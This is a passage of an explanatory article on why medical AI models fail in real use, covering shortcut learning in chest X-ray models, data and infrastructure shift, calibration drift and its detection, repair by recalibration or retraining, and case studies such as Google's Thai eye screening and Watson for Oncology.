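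In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then tested four models, including two foundation models, on the edited images. Adding a single disease changed every model's scores for the other diseases too. The models may have learned that sick people tend to have several problems at once. However, for most of the diseases, the generator also added an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of images, so some of the score changes may have been correct.

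Some newer models take an image and a question about it, then answer in words. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five of them on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two answered "no" for all 432 cases of collapsed lung, often with a fluent description of a healthy lung. These two scored 53% and 52% overall, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so overall accuracy alone would have given a buyer reason to reject them. MedGemma, the most accurate model at 70%, better shows what an average can hide. It detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, but only by also flagging 68% of the images without it.

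These models can also answer questions about an image without using it. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) selected medical questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. With the images removed, models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because they had memorised some questions or learned which answers are common. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that frontier models' accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy they gained when the images were included. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

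### Finding shortcuts before launch

Testing on outside data exposes shortcuts that don't carry over to other hospitals. A systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms found that 81% did worse on outside data. But a drop alone doesn't show the cause, because patients, scanners and labels may all differ. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes prostate-scan models whose AUROC fell by an average of 0.05 when the scanner's manufacturer or the scanning method changed.

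A good result on data from other hospitals does not rule out a shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung could score well at any of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the data from the new hospitals, using it as a shortcut will raise the score on both.

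Subgroup audits can find shortcuts that outside data miss. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of a gap between men and women in the detection of collapsed lungs to chest drains: the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. But someone has to know which subgroups to compare. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to choose them:

| Method | Result | Weakness |
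|---|---|---|
| Experts list and label subgroups in advance | Found the missed subtle hip fractures | Slow, and limited to subgroups the experts think of |
| A clinician reviews the model's errors | Found the chest drains | May miss rare subgroups |
| A program groups images that look similar to the model | One group with many errors had drains in 17% of images, and one with few errors had them in 84% | Did not separate the subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays |

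The automated method may also fail to put images that differ in some unrecorded technical way into a separate group. This is because, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation between images.

Editing an image tests cause and effect directly, because the rest of the picture stays the same. But it tests only the clues that someone thinks to change, and the edit may introduce new ones, as the unrequested enlarged hearts show. Cooke and colleagues also used edited images for training, which improved the AUROC for five of six diseases on outside data, but the new model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

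Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. DeGrave and colleagues used them to identify the markers and shoulders as clues, then confirmed this by editing the images. On its own, a heat map shows which area influenced the model but not which feature of that area it used. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most parts of an image, so a highlighted lung does not prove that the model used signs of disease. Cooke and colleagues add that such tools cannot measure how much a shortcut contributes to performance.

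Developers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one technical property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate patients with COVID-19 from the others, the property is a potential shortcut. The method flagged both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from BIMCV, the source of the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. Models trained on the Spanish dataset still failed elsewhere, perhaps because its negative images came from another collection or because the models used a shortcut other than sharpness or contrast.

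In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a project supply images both with and without the disease. This makes the hospital a much weaker clue, provided the disease is about equally common in each hospital's images. It would not help with chest drains, which doctors insert after the diagnosis at any hospital. To avoid that clue, developers would need X-rays taken before treatment.

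## What changes between the training data and the patients a model meets?

A shortcut fails at a new hospital when the clue is no longer associated with the disease there. Models that use no shortcuts can also perform worse at a new hospital or over time because of data shift, which is any difference between the new patients or their records and those in the training data.

### Patients, disease frequency and the link between them

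Let X be a patient's recorded data and Y the label, such as whether the patient has an infection. P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs. A data shift is a difference in P(X, Y) between training and use. There are two ways to split it into parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the risk for patients with given data, which the model tries to estimate. P(X | Y) is how the illness shows up in the data. Researchers name the simplest shifts after the part that changes:

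- Covariate shift is a change in the patients, P(X). More older people arrive, but an 80-year-old with given test results has the same risk as before.
- Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in how common the disease is, P(Y). The disease looks the same in those who have it.
- Concept shift is a change in the link between data and outcome, P(Y | X). For example, a new treatment might lower the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before.

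A new scanner can change how the same disease looks in an image while disease frequency stays the same. But *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes combinations of shifts as more common than not in healthcare.

The kind of shift determines which performance measure gets worse. Suppose a model estimates the risk of illness from a single blood test with three possible results. It was trained on data from hospital A, where 20% of patients are ill. The table shows how many patients with each result are ill, per 1,000 patients at each hospital.

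| Test result | Model's risk | Hospital A (training) | Hospital B (rarer disease) | Hospital C (different patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 of 125 (24%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Middling | 20% | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Normal | 4% | 20 of 500 (4%) | 5 of 575 (0.9%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| AUROC | | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.645 |

At hospital B only 5% of patients are ill, but the illness affects the test in the same way. The model's predicted risks add up to 158 cases, but only 50 occur. Its AUROC doesn't change, because the AUROC compares ill patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. At hospital C every predicted risk is correct, but the AUROC falls because most patients have the same middling test result and the model can't tell them apart.

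A team can repair the risks at hospital B without retraining the model, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out. Bayes' rule gives the correction, where odds are p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

For a high result, the old odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The prevalence odds fell from 0.25 to 0.053, and multiplying 1.5 by 0.053 ÷ 0.25 gives new odds of about 0.32, a risk of 24%. The team needs only the new prevalence, which it can often estimate from a small sample.

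The correction is exact only if the disease looks the same in both places. Lasko and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does. The causes of a disease vary in how common they are from place to place, and a disease may be a collection of subtypes, some easier to predict than others. A hospital with fewer cases may therefore also have a different mix of subtypes. A model can even do better at a new hospital if more of the patients there have the easily predicted subtypes.

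### Where shifts come from

Healthcare providers differ in whom they treat. A model built on hospital admissions may give the wrong risks in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of illness. Hospitals also differ in how they measure and record data. Butler and colleagues mention the Glasgow coma scale, a consciousness score that can vary with who assesses the patient, and imaging software whose updates alter the images. According to Lasko and colleagues, even two hospitals that both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, may give equivalent tests different codes. A model that looks for one code would then count the other hospital's patients as untested.

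Similar changes happen over time within a single hospital. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so staff recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A broader change came when US hospitals moved from the ninth version of the International Classification of Diseases, with about 13,000 codes, to the tenth, with about 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues used records from one US medical centre to train a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital, then tested every model on every year. Both the data and the models' performance fell into two groups of years, before and after the new codes, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad categories to soften the change. But the dates in this dataset are accurate only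 to within a year, so other changes around the same time may have contributed.

The surge in Epic's sepsis alerts across 24 US hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was much more sudden. Because the hospitals had fewer patients, alerts per patient rose even faster than the total. Like sepsis, COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and organ damage, so the hospitals may have had more patients with abnormal readings, which is a change in X. The same readings may also have become less likely to mean the kind of sepsis that antibiotics treat, which is a change in the link between X and Y. The number of alerts isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because a hospital with more true sepsis would also get more alerts.

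### When the live data differ from the stored data

Developers usually build a model on a research database and then run it on a live data feed. The two sources can differ for the same patient on the same day. This difference, called infrastructure shift, is easy to mistake for change over time because the live test always comes later. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, separated the two effects by extracting the same year of records from both sources.

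The researchers' model estimates each day whether an adult inpatient will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They trained a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs on 175,934 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2013 and 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021 they ran it on live data for 26,864 stays without showing clinicians the scores. They later extracted data for the same stays from the research database and scored them again.

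| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, counted as 1 for an infection and 0 for none, so lower is better. The first two rows differ in time but not in data source, and the last two differ in source but not in time. The total gap is therefore the sum of two parts:

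performance gap = effect of time + effect of infrastructure

The AUROC fell by 0.011. The live feed lowered it by 0.016, but time raised it by 0.005, since the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year when it had the stored data. Time accounts for most of the gap in the Brier score, adding 0.023, while the live feed added 0.003. The paper's abstract attributes the gap mainly to infrastructure shift, which is true only of the AUROC.

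Even that result is uncertain. The two years contained only 157 and 188 infections, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop in AUROC runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no drop. The Brier scores also show that the predicted risks were far too high in both years. Only 0.7% of patients in the second year developed the infection, and predicting a 0.7% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's scores could be used to rank patients, but not as probabilities of infection.

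The study is more useful for showing why the two sources differed. Records took between a day and a week to reach the research database, while the live feed had a delay of less than eight hours. Even eight hours matters, because staff often enter a measurement later and backdate it. If a nurse finds a fever at 8:00 and enters it at 11:00 under the original time, a model that runs at 9:00 doesn't have the reading. The research database lists it under 8:00, so a test on stored data gives the model a value it could not have had at 9:00. This is leakage, and a developer who checks only the recorded times will not notice it.

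Other entries change after staff make them. Doctors revise the start and end dates of drugs, laboratories rename a result after further testing, and the flag that marks a result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. A patient's inpatient status can change too, so the researchers had to use the hospital's live census to decide whom to score. Some differences were faults. Both sources received the same ward locations from the health record but processed them inconsistently. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days.

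Between the two sources, 77% of the inputs differed at least once, though only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues took data from the first half of the year and replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored versions. Replacing the data on drugs from earlier hospital visits raised the AUROC the most, from 0.769 to 0.787. This was unexpected, since a patient's past should not change, but the live system had to combine both sources to cover the previous 90 days, and it identified earlier admissions by inpatient status, which can change.

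A hospital can fix inconsistent processing by using the same code for both sources, but it has to replace entries that staff keep revising with inputs that change less. The Michigan team replaced drug orders, which doctors often cancel, with records of drugs that patients had received. The researchers also want databases that can reconstruct the record as it stood at any past moment, which would let developers train a model on the kind of data it will have in use.

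### Four systems after launch

Ötles and colleagues compared two years, while *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time, and the study excluded systems that the organisation had retrained.

Its main measure is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 83%, and a predicted 5% to about 11%.

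| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before launch | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: poor outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

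In systems A and B, the calibration slope fell clearly within six months, while the AUROC hardly moved. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have missed the problem at first. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration drifts first. On average, the slope fell by 0.11 in the first six months and the AUROC by 0.02, but the two measures have different scales, so the larger number doesn't prove a larger deterioration. System D doesn't fit the pattern well, since its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months and its total fall of 0.07 was the largest of the four.

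Kopanitsa then looked for changes associated with the falling slopes. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, so a coefficient of −0.42 means that the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing inputs were one standard deviation higher.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Later inputs | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
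| Change in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The decline was more closely related to changes in the data feed than to changes in the patients, whose demographics had no clear effect in any system. In systems A and B, the missing values were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A hospital can count missing values immediately, but outcomes took one to three days to arrive for system A, up to two weeks for system B (sepsis) and up to eight weeks for system C (outpatient diagnoses). An early warning from missing data is therefore much more useful for system C than for system A.

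The timing of the warning is less certain. Kopanitsa writes that missing and late inputs "precede or co-evolve with" the decline, and a signal that appears at the same time as the decline gives little advance warning. Each system also supplied only 18 to 24 monthly data points, and any two quantities that drift steadily over the same period will appear related.

The falling slopes have other possible explanations. Some of the early decline may be infrastructure shift, if the tests before launch used stored records. Clinicians who act on an alert can also prevent the outcome, which makes a sound model look wrong. The largest declines were in systems A and B, the two that called ward or emergency staff to patients. Kopanitsa acknowledges this, but the analysis doesn't account for it. The study has one author and covers one organisation, and outsiders can't check the results because the systems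 are anonymous and the data restricted. It is still good evidence that models can decline within months of launch, though a weak guide to how fast they decline elsewhere.

### Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

Counting missing inputs will not reveal a change in the patients themselves. For that, a hospital can compare the distribution of recent data with that of the training data, which requires no outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tried this on the records of 143,049 patients in the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a neural network with 91 inputs, estimated every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector worked in four steps:

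1. Train a model on the earlier patients.
2. Run it on earlier and recent patients and keep only its predictions, which reduces 91 inputs to a simple summary.
3. Measure how similar the predictions are within each group and between the two groups. If patients resemble their own group more than the other one, the distributions differ.
4. Report a shift if chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

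The detector found shifts between age groups and between patients from different sources, such as nursing homes, but none between men and women. It also found that a model built in academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but one built in community hospitals did not transfer to academic hospitals.

The results for laboratory tests were less predictable. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, it found shifts when there was a change in how often two other blood tests were done. These shifts coincided with a 0.12 fall in AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. A hospital that watched only for new equipment would have missed them.

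The detector found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. A rolling comparison of the latest 14 days found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown. A long window can hide a brief disruption, but shortening the window leaves fewer patients to compare, which makes real changes harder to distinguish from chance.

Methods that monitor only a model's inputs and predictions can't detect every shift. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before, the inputs and predictions don't change, and only the outcomes will show that the predicted risks are now too high.

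### Why a detected shift may be harmless

Detectors also raise alarms about changes that don't matter. With enough patients, a statistical test can detect a difference too small to affect anyone's care. A change may also affect an input that the model hardly uses. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that many shifts leave a model's performance unchanged and that some improve it. The infection model at Michigan ranked patients significantly better in March 2020, when the pandemic had just disrupted the hospital, than in March 2021.

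Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a detector that should respond only to harmful shifts. It generates many slightly different versions of a model that all fit the training data. These versions mostly agree on patients like those in the training data. The developer repeatedly samples such patients, records the largest share of predictions in each sample on which any version disagrees with the original model, and sets the alarm threshold near the top of the recorded values. If disagreement on new patients exceeds the threshold, the training data probably didn't determine what to predict for them. If the versions still agree, the model probably still works, even if the patients are different. The researchers proved that the method catches harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions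 about the shift, which a hospital without outcome data can't confirm.

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can work out how much each change contributed to a decline in a model's performance. Zhang and colleagues estimate how the model would have performed if only some of the changes had happened, then average each change's effect over every order in which the changes could have occurred. Suppose a new patient mix alone would lower accuracy by 2 percentage points, a new laboratory method alone would lower it by 3, and both together lower it by 9. The patient mix reduces accuracy by 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4. The laboratory method's share, calculated the same way, is 5, so the hospital would have reason to check the laboratory first. But the calculation requires knowing which variables cause which, and Zhang and colleagues show that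 two different causes can produce exactly the same drop.

### Recalibrate, retrain or rely on stable causes?

The right repair depends on what changed.

| Repair | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data feed or the measurement | Infrastructure shift, new equipment | Someone has to find the fault |
| Recalibrate the risks | Changed disease frequency, drifting calibration | Doesn't improve the ranking of patients |
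| Retrain on recent patients | A changed link between data and outcome | Needs many recent outcomes |
| Use only inputs with a stable link to the outcome | Changes that developers can foresee | Gives up useful information |

Recalibration usually adjusts just two numbers, a and b:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

Recalibration needs so little information that a few hundred recent patients may be enough if the outcome is fairly common. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Recalibration could therefore have restored the slope of Kopanitsa's sepsis system, but not the 0.05 it had lost in AUROC. If missing inputs caused the problem, recalibration would also be a poor long-term repair, because the risks would be wrong again as soon as someone fixed the data feed.

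Retraining can restore the ranking too. In a simulation on past records, Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model after a detected shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. The best version used the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long on recent patients erased what the model had learned from earlier ones. They reported that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with no updating. This figure is probably an error, because the AUROC can't exceed 1. A gain of 0.44 would mean the unchanged model scored 0.56 or less, yet the study reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for several large groups of patients. The study also didn't compare retraining with recalibration alone, so it doesn't show whether recalibration would have been enough.

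A third approach is to prepare for the shift before launch. Butler and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what, marking the links that are likely to vary between hospitals, and preferring inputs that those links don't affect. One example is a model that predicts severe dementia within two years from a protein biomarker and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe the drug only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there means that severe dementia is near. Others prescribe it at the first signs. A model trained at the first kind of clinic would greatly overstate the risk at the second. Butler and colleagues would leave the prescription out and keep the biomarker, or keep both and adjust for the new clinic's policy if data from that clinic are available in advance.

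Lasko and colleagues argue that removing all unstable information from a model's inputs could ruin the model, because nearly everything in a health record depends on local habits, such as who orders a test and when. In one example, Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked, using training and test groups of different ages. Removing the effect of age from the inputs made the predictions worse in every comparison, because age also carried information about smoking. Giving more weight to training participants who resembled the test group helped a simple linear model but harmed a more flexible one, which predicted better than the linear model in any case.

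Butler and colleagues accept that an unstable input may be worth keeping if the model's performance drops only slightly when the input changes, and they suggest stress tests to check this. They argue for their framework but report no experiments showing that teams who follow it build better models. The framework also depends on the diagram being right. For example, the biomarker counts as stable only if every clinic measures it the same way, and laboratories often don't.

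The framework's strongest point is that statistics alone can't identify the right fix. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the vital signs have a different distribution. The investigators give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This would be reasonable if the patients were different, but it hardly helps. They then learn that the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to convert the readings, which nobody could have learned from the readings alone.

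## Which assumptions go unwritten, and does documentation expose them?

A model works only if certain conditions hold where it is used, and developers often take these conditions so much for granted that they never write them down. In the sepsis example, staff at each hospital knew which monitors they used but had no reason to tell the model's developers.

### What a model takes for granted

Several of the examples below come from CHARTwatch, an early-warning system for general medicine patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It alerts staff when a patient is at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its launch in unusual detail.

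| Assumption | Clinical example |
|---|---|
| Which patients the model scores | COVID-19 moved general medicine patients to other wards in Toronto, so the team had to make sure the software still found them |
| Which data exist by what hour | Epic's sepsis scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available |
| What a missing value means | CHARTwatch fills a gap with the patient's last result or, if there is none, with an average |
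| Which equipment produced the data | The Toronto hospital switched to a more sensitive troponin test, and the team had to rescale the results |
| Who acts on the output | After a CHARTwatch alert, staff should check vital signs every four hours; they did so after about 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% later |
| Whether they have the capacity | Rural nurses used a device to send results to city cardiologists, who were often too busy to look at them, according to Harvard (2019) |

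Missing values are easy to overlook because the software always fills the gap with something. A blank troponin result can mean that the doctor saw no reason to test, that the sample is still in the laboratory, or that the database connection has failed. The patient is probably well in the first case, may be having a heart attack in the second, and could be in any condition in the third. CHARTwatch also records whether each test was done and how long ago, so the model can use a missing result as information. This helps only while results go missing for the same reasons. Early versions also used medication records and nurses' notes, until a trial run with hidden scores revealed unreliable database connections. The team removed both inputs without losing accuracy. If it had kept them, a broken connection might have made a patient appear to be taking no drugs.

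A project can record capacity as a number. The Toronto clinicians said they could accept two false alerts for each true one. The developers chose a threshold at which they expected 40% of alerted patients to deteriorate, or 1.5 false alerts for each true one. In live use, only 27% did, or 2.7 false alerts for each true one. Staff may have prevented some of the predicted events, which would make good alerts look false. But the rate had already fallen to 31% while the scores were hidden from staff, so treatment prompted by the alerts can't explain most of the shortfall.

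### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Several such assumptions failed together in Google's trial of an eye-screening model in Thailand. The model screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Most patients lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*.

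Nurses already photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, but a reply could take ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google's model could give a result in less than ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) used observation and interviews over eight months to study how nurses at 11 clinics used the model.

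The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones, because a guess from a blurred image could be dangerous. In the clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In *From Proof of Concept to Production*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng notes that nurses in some clinics took the pictures with the ceiling lights on. He also describes a nurse who could not get one clean image of a retina, so she took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from both, which the developers had not planned for.

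When the software rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a considerable burden for people without a car or paid time off, and nurses resented the referral when they could see no sign of disease in the image. Some patients avoided the screening because they feared the result would send them straight to a hospital. The software also had to upload every image for processing. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the slow connection had allowed only ten screenings in the first two hours.

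Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the protocol during the study. Eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel. However, this gave specialists back some of the work that the model was meant to take over. Where the system worked, nurses could refer patients with clear signs of disease immediately, and one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own found it a great help.

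*AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) blames the problems on a poor understanding of how the clinics worked, and argues that nurses and patients could have pointed them out before launch. They could plausibly have warned about the internet connections and the travel, but the researchers had also done some fieldwork before launch, so visiting clinics early does not guarantee that such problems will be found. The earlier accuracy test on Thai patients had a more specific gap. It used only images good enough to grade, so its results did not apply to patients whose images the model would reject.

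### What later studies found

The model performed well in Thailand on images it could grade. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The model detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its results, and its specificity was almost the same. The screening led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, including referrals for ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy.

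Commenting on that study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that slow connections and camera problems still had no proven solution. They also warn that patients may be unable to get specialist care after a referral. If they can't, a more sensitive model would lengthen the queue without saving anyone's sight.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) provide another check in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, which sampled one image from each of 4,537 patients screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The clinics took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was usable, they dilated the pupils with drops and tried again.

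| | Model | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Images rated ungradable | 947 (20.9%) | 596 (13.1%) |
| Sensitivity for severe retinopathy, gradable images | 97.0% | reference standard |
| Specificity for severe retinopathy, gradable images | 96.4% | reference standard |

The model rated four more severe cases as moderate, but the clinics would still have referred those patients. Its results on image quality were weaker. Specialists could read at least 351 of the 947 images that the model rejected as ungradable. The model found moderate or worse retinopathy in fewer images (674), and the clinics referred patients for either reason. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients.

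The model therefore rejected about a fifth of the images in India too. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle adjust it. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a report that using handheld cameras without dilating the pupils reduces the share of gradable images by about 20%.

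Published accuracy figures often hide this problem because they exclude ungradable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 30 studies had done so. The same paper found that AI screening made patients more likely to attend their referral appointments, a benefit in a country where the alternative is a ten-week wait. Google now licenses the model to partners in India and Thailand. The Thai partner plans to offer screening to about a million people over ten years, according to The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

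### Whose practice did Watson for Oncology encode?

The unwritten assumptions in IBM's Watson for Oncology were about the doctors who had supplied the labels, rather than the clinics, as in Thailand. When a doctor entered a cancer patient's details, the software listed which treatments it recommended, which to consider and which to avoid. IBM advertised that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the system. A buyer could easily have assumed that it had learned from the centre's patient records and outcomes.

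In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations about Watson for Oncology, the company's system for recommending cancer treatments. The training cases were synthetic, with patients made up by doctors, and there were 635 cases for lung cancer but only 106 for ovarian cancer. The target was the treatment that would help a patient most, but the label was the treatment that a few specialists in each type of cancer, at one wealthy American hospital, would have chosen. Because the patients were invented, there were no outcomes to show whether those choices were right.

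One argument for training a system on invented cases is that they can cover rare combinations of illnesses and new drugs for which few outcomes have been recorded. One of the centre's oncologists openly defended its bias to STAT in 2017, arguing that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial. A hospital that wanted a second opinion from the centre's doctors in New York might have accepted that bias.

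The system's opinion did not match doctors' choices equally well at every hospital. Researchers in Bengaluru found that it agreed with their own specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, whereas a Chinese study found agreement in only 12% of stomach cancers. The Chinese researchers suspected that differences in how common the disease was and in which drugs doctors used explained the low agreement. Both studies measured agreement, not survival, so they don't show whether the system or the doctors were right. Even 93% agreement may not mean the system was useful, because it mostly recommended what the doctors already intended to do.

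The IBM presentations also included an unsafe recommendation. For a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, the system suggested a drug that carries a warning about severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this had happened in testing and not with a real patient, and the reporting did not document harm to anyone. Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* judged IBM's wider Watson health project not practical or flexible enough at scale. IBM eventually sold the project off in parts.

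### Documents that ask for the assumptions

Researchers have designed several kinds of document to disclose such facts. The documents differ in who fills them in and who is meant to read them.

| Document | Written by | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | People who create a dataset | Why and how did they collect the data? Who is in it? How did they label and clean it? Which uses should others avoid? |
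| Model card | Developers of a model | What is it for? What data did they train and test it on? How does performance vary between groups and conditions? |
| Model Facts label | Developers and a hospital, for clinicians | What does the model predict? Where has anyone tested it? When should staff use it, and when not? |
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers who publish a prediction model | Who were the patients? How and when did the researchers measure the inputs and the outcome? What did they do about missing data? |
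| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers who judge a published model | Were the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis sound, and do they fit the intended use? |

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets modelled on those that accompany electronic components. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. In 2020, a team at Duke University published the one-page Model Facts label, which resembles a medicine label. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a checklist of 27 items, one of which covers how users should handle poor or unavailable input data. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it.

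TRIPOD+AI sets out what a study should report, and reviewers use PROBAST+AI to assess the study's risk of bias and applicability. If a study of an eye-screening model clearly stated that it had excluded every ungradable image, it would meet the reporting standard on that point. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI should still ask whether the remaining images represent the patients a clinic will see.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) suggests seven questions clinicians can ask about a tool, starting with what decision it changes and ending with who is accountable when it fails. By the paper's standard, a tool is unready if nobody can explain what staff should do differently when its output appears.

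### A sample card

This card describes an invented model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The right-hand column is for the buyer.

| Line on the card | Entry | Question it should prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Choose patients for a nurse's phone call within 48 hours of discharge | Can a phone call prevent the readmissions that the model predicts? |
| Patients | Adults sent home from the medical wards of one city hospital, 2021–2024 | Has anyone tested it on surgical patients, or in a rural hospital? |
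| Label | Unplanned return to the same hospital within 30 days | What about patients who died at home or went to another hospital? |
| Inputs | Age, past admissions, last blood results, diagnosis codes | When do the diagnosis codes enter the record? |
| Missing values | Replaced with the average | Was the test unnecessary, or is the result late? |
| Equipment | Blood results from the hospital's own laboratory | Does our laboratory use the same tests and units? |
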